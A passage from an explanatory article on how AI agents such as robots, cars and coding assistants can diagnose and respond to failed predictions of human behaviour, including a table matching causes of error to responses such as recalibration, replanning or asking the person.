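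Selecting training cases by regret can also bias the model. Perfectly calibrated 95% forecasts still fail 5% of the time, and those failures may all produce high regret. An acceptance model retrained only on those failures would learn to predict rejection where acceptance is likely. The driving scenes included plenty of ordinary behaviour as well as failures, which may be why retraining on them didn't worsen predictions in low-regret scenes. A developer working with single verdicts would need to add ordinary cases or correct for the selection.

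The calculation also assumes that everyone else would have acted the same way whatever the robot did. This is reasonable for a stopped truck, but less reasonable for a driver who would have braked if the robot had moved over, or a reviewer who would have read a shorter change more carefully.

### Matching the response to the cause

None of these studies tested all five responses on the same failures, so the matches below rest mainly on how each method works.

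| Cause of the error | Suitable response | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Keep the model and the plan | Overreacting to an outcome the model allowed for |
| A slip by the person | Ask for a second look | Retraining on a mistake |
| A wrong belief about the goal | Update the belief and replan | Finishing a task that no longer fits |
| A real change in the person | Replan and give old evidence less weight | Discarding evidence that is still useful |
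| A factor the model leaves out | Trust the model less, then ask | Explaining the behaviour with the wrong listed goal |
| An overconfident model | Widen the prediction sets, then recalibrate or retrain | Sets so wide that the agent can't act |

The agent won't know at first which row it is in. It can trust the model less and widen the sets without knowing, so these responses suit a drone or a car that has to move immediately, though they usually lose some time. BayesBeliefAgent's kind of replanning works only if the partner's new behaviour is already on the agent's list. If the model has no description for what the person is doing, the agent will replace one unsuitable plan with another. Low confidence under every listed explanation suggests this has happened, and that is a good time to ask the person.

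The coding assistant has more time, so after one rejection it can first check whether its earlier forecasts were overconfident. If they weren't, it can either carry on or ask the reviewer a short question. If they were, it has no reason to ask the reviewer for an explanation, and its developers should correct the forecasts.
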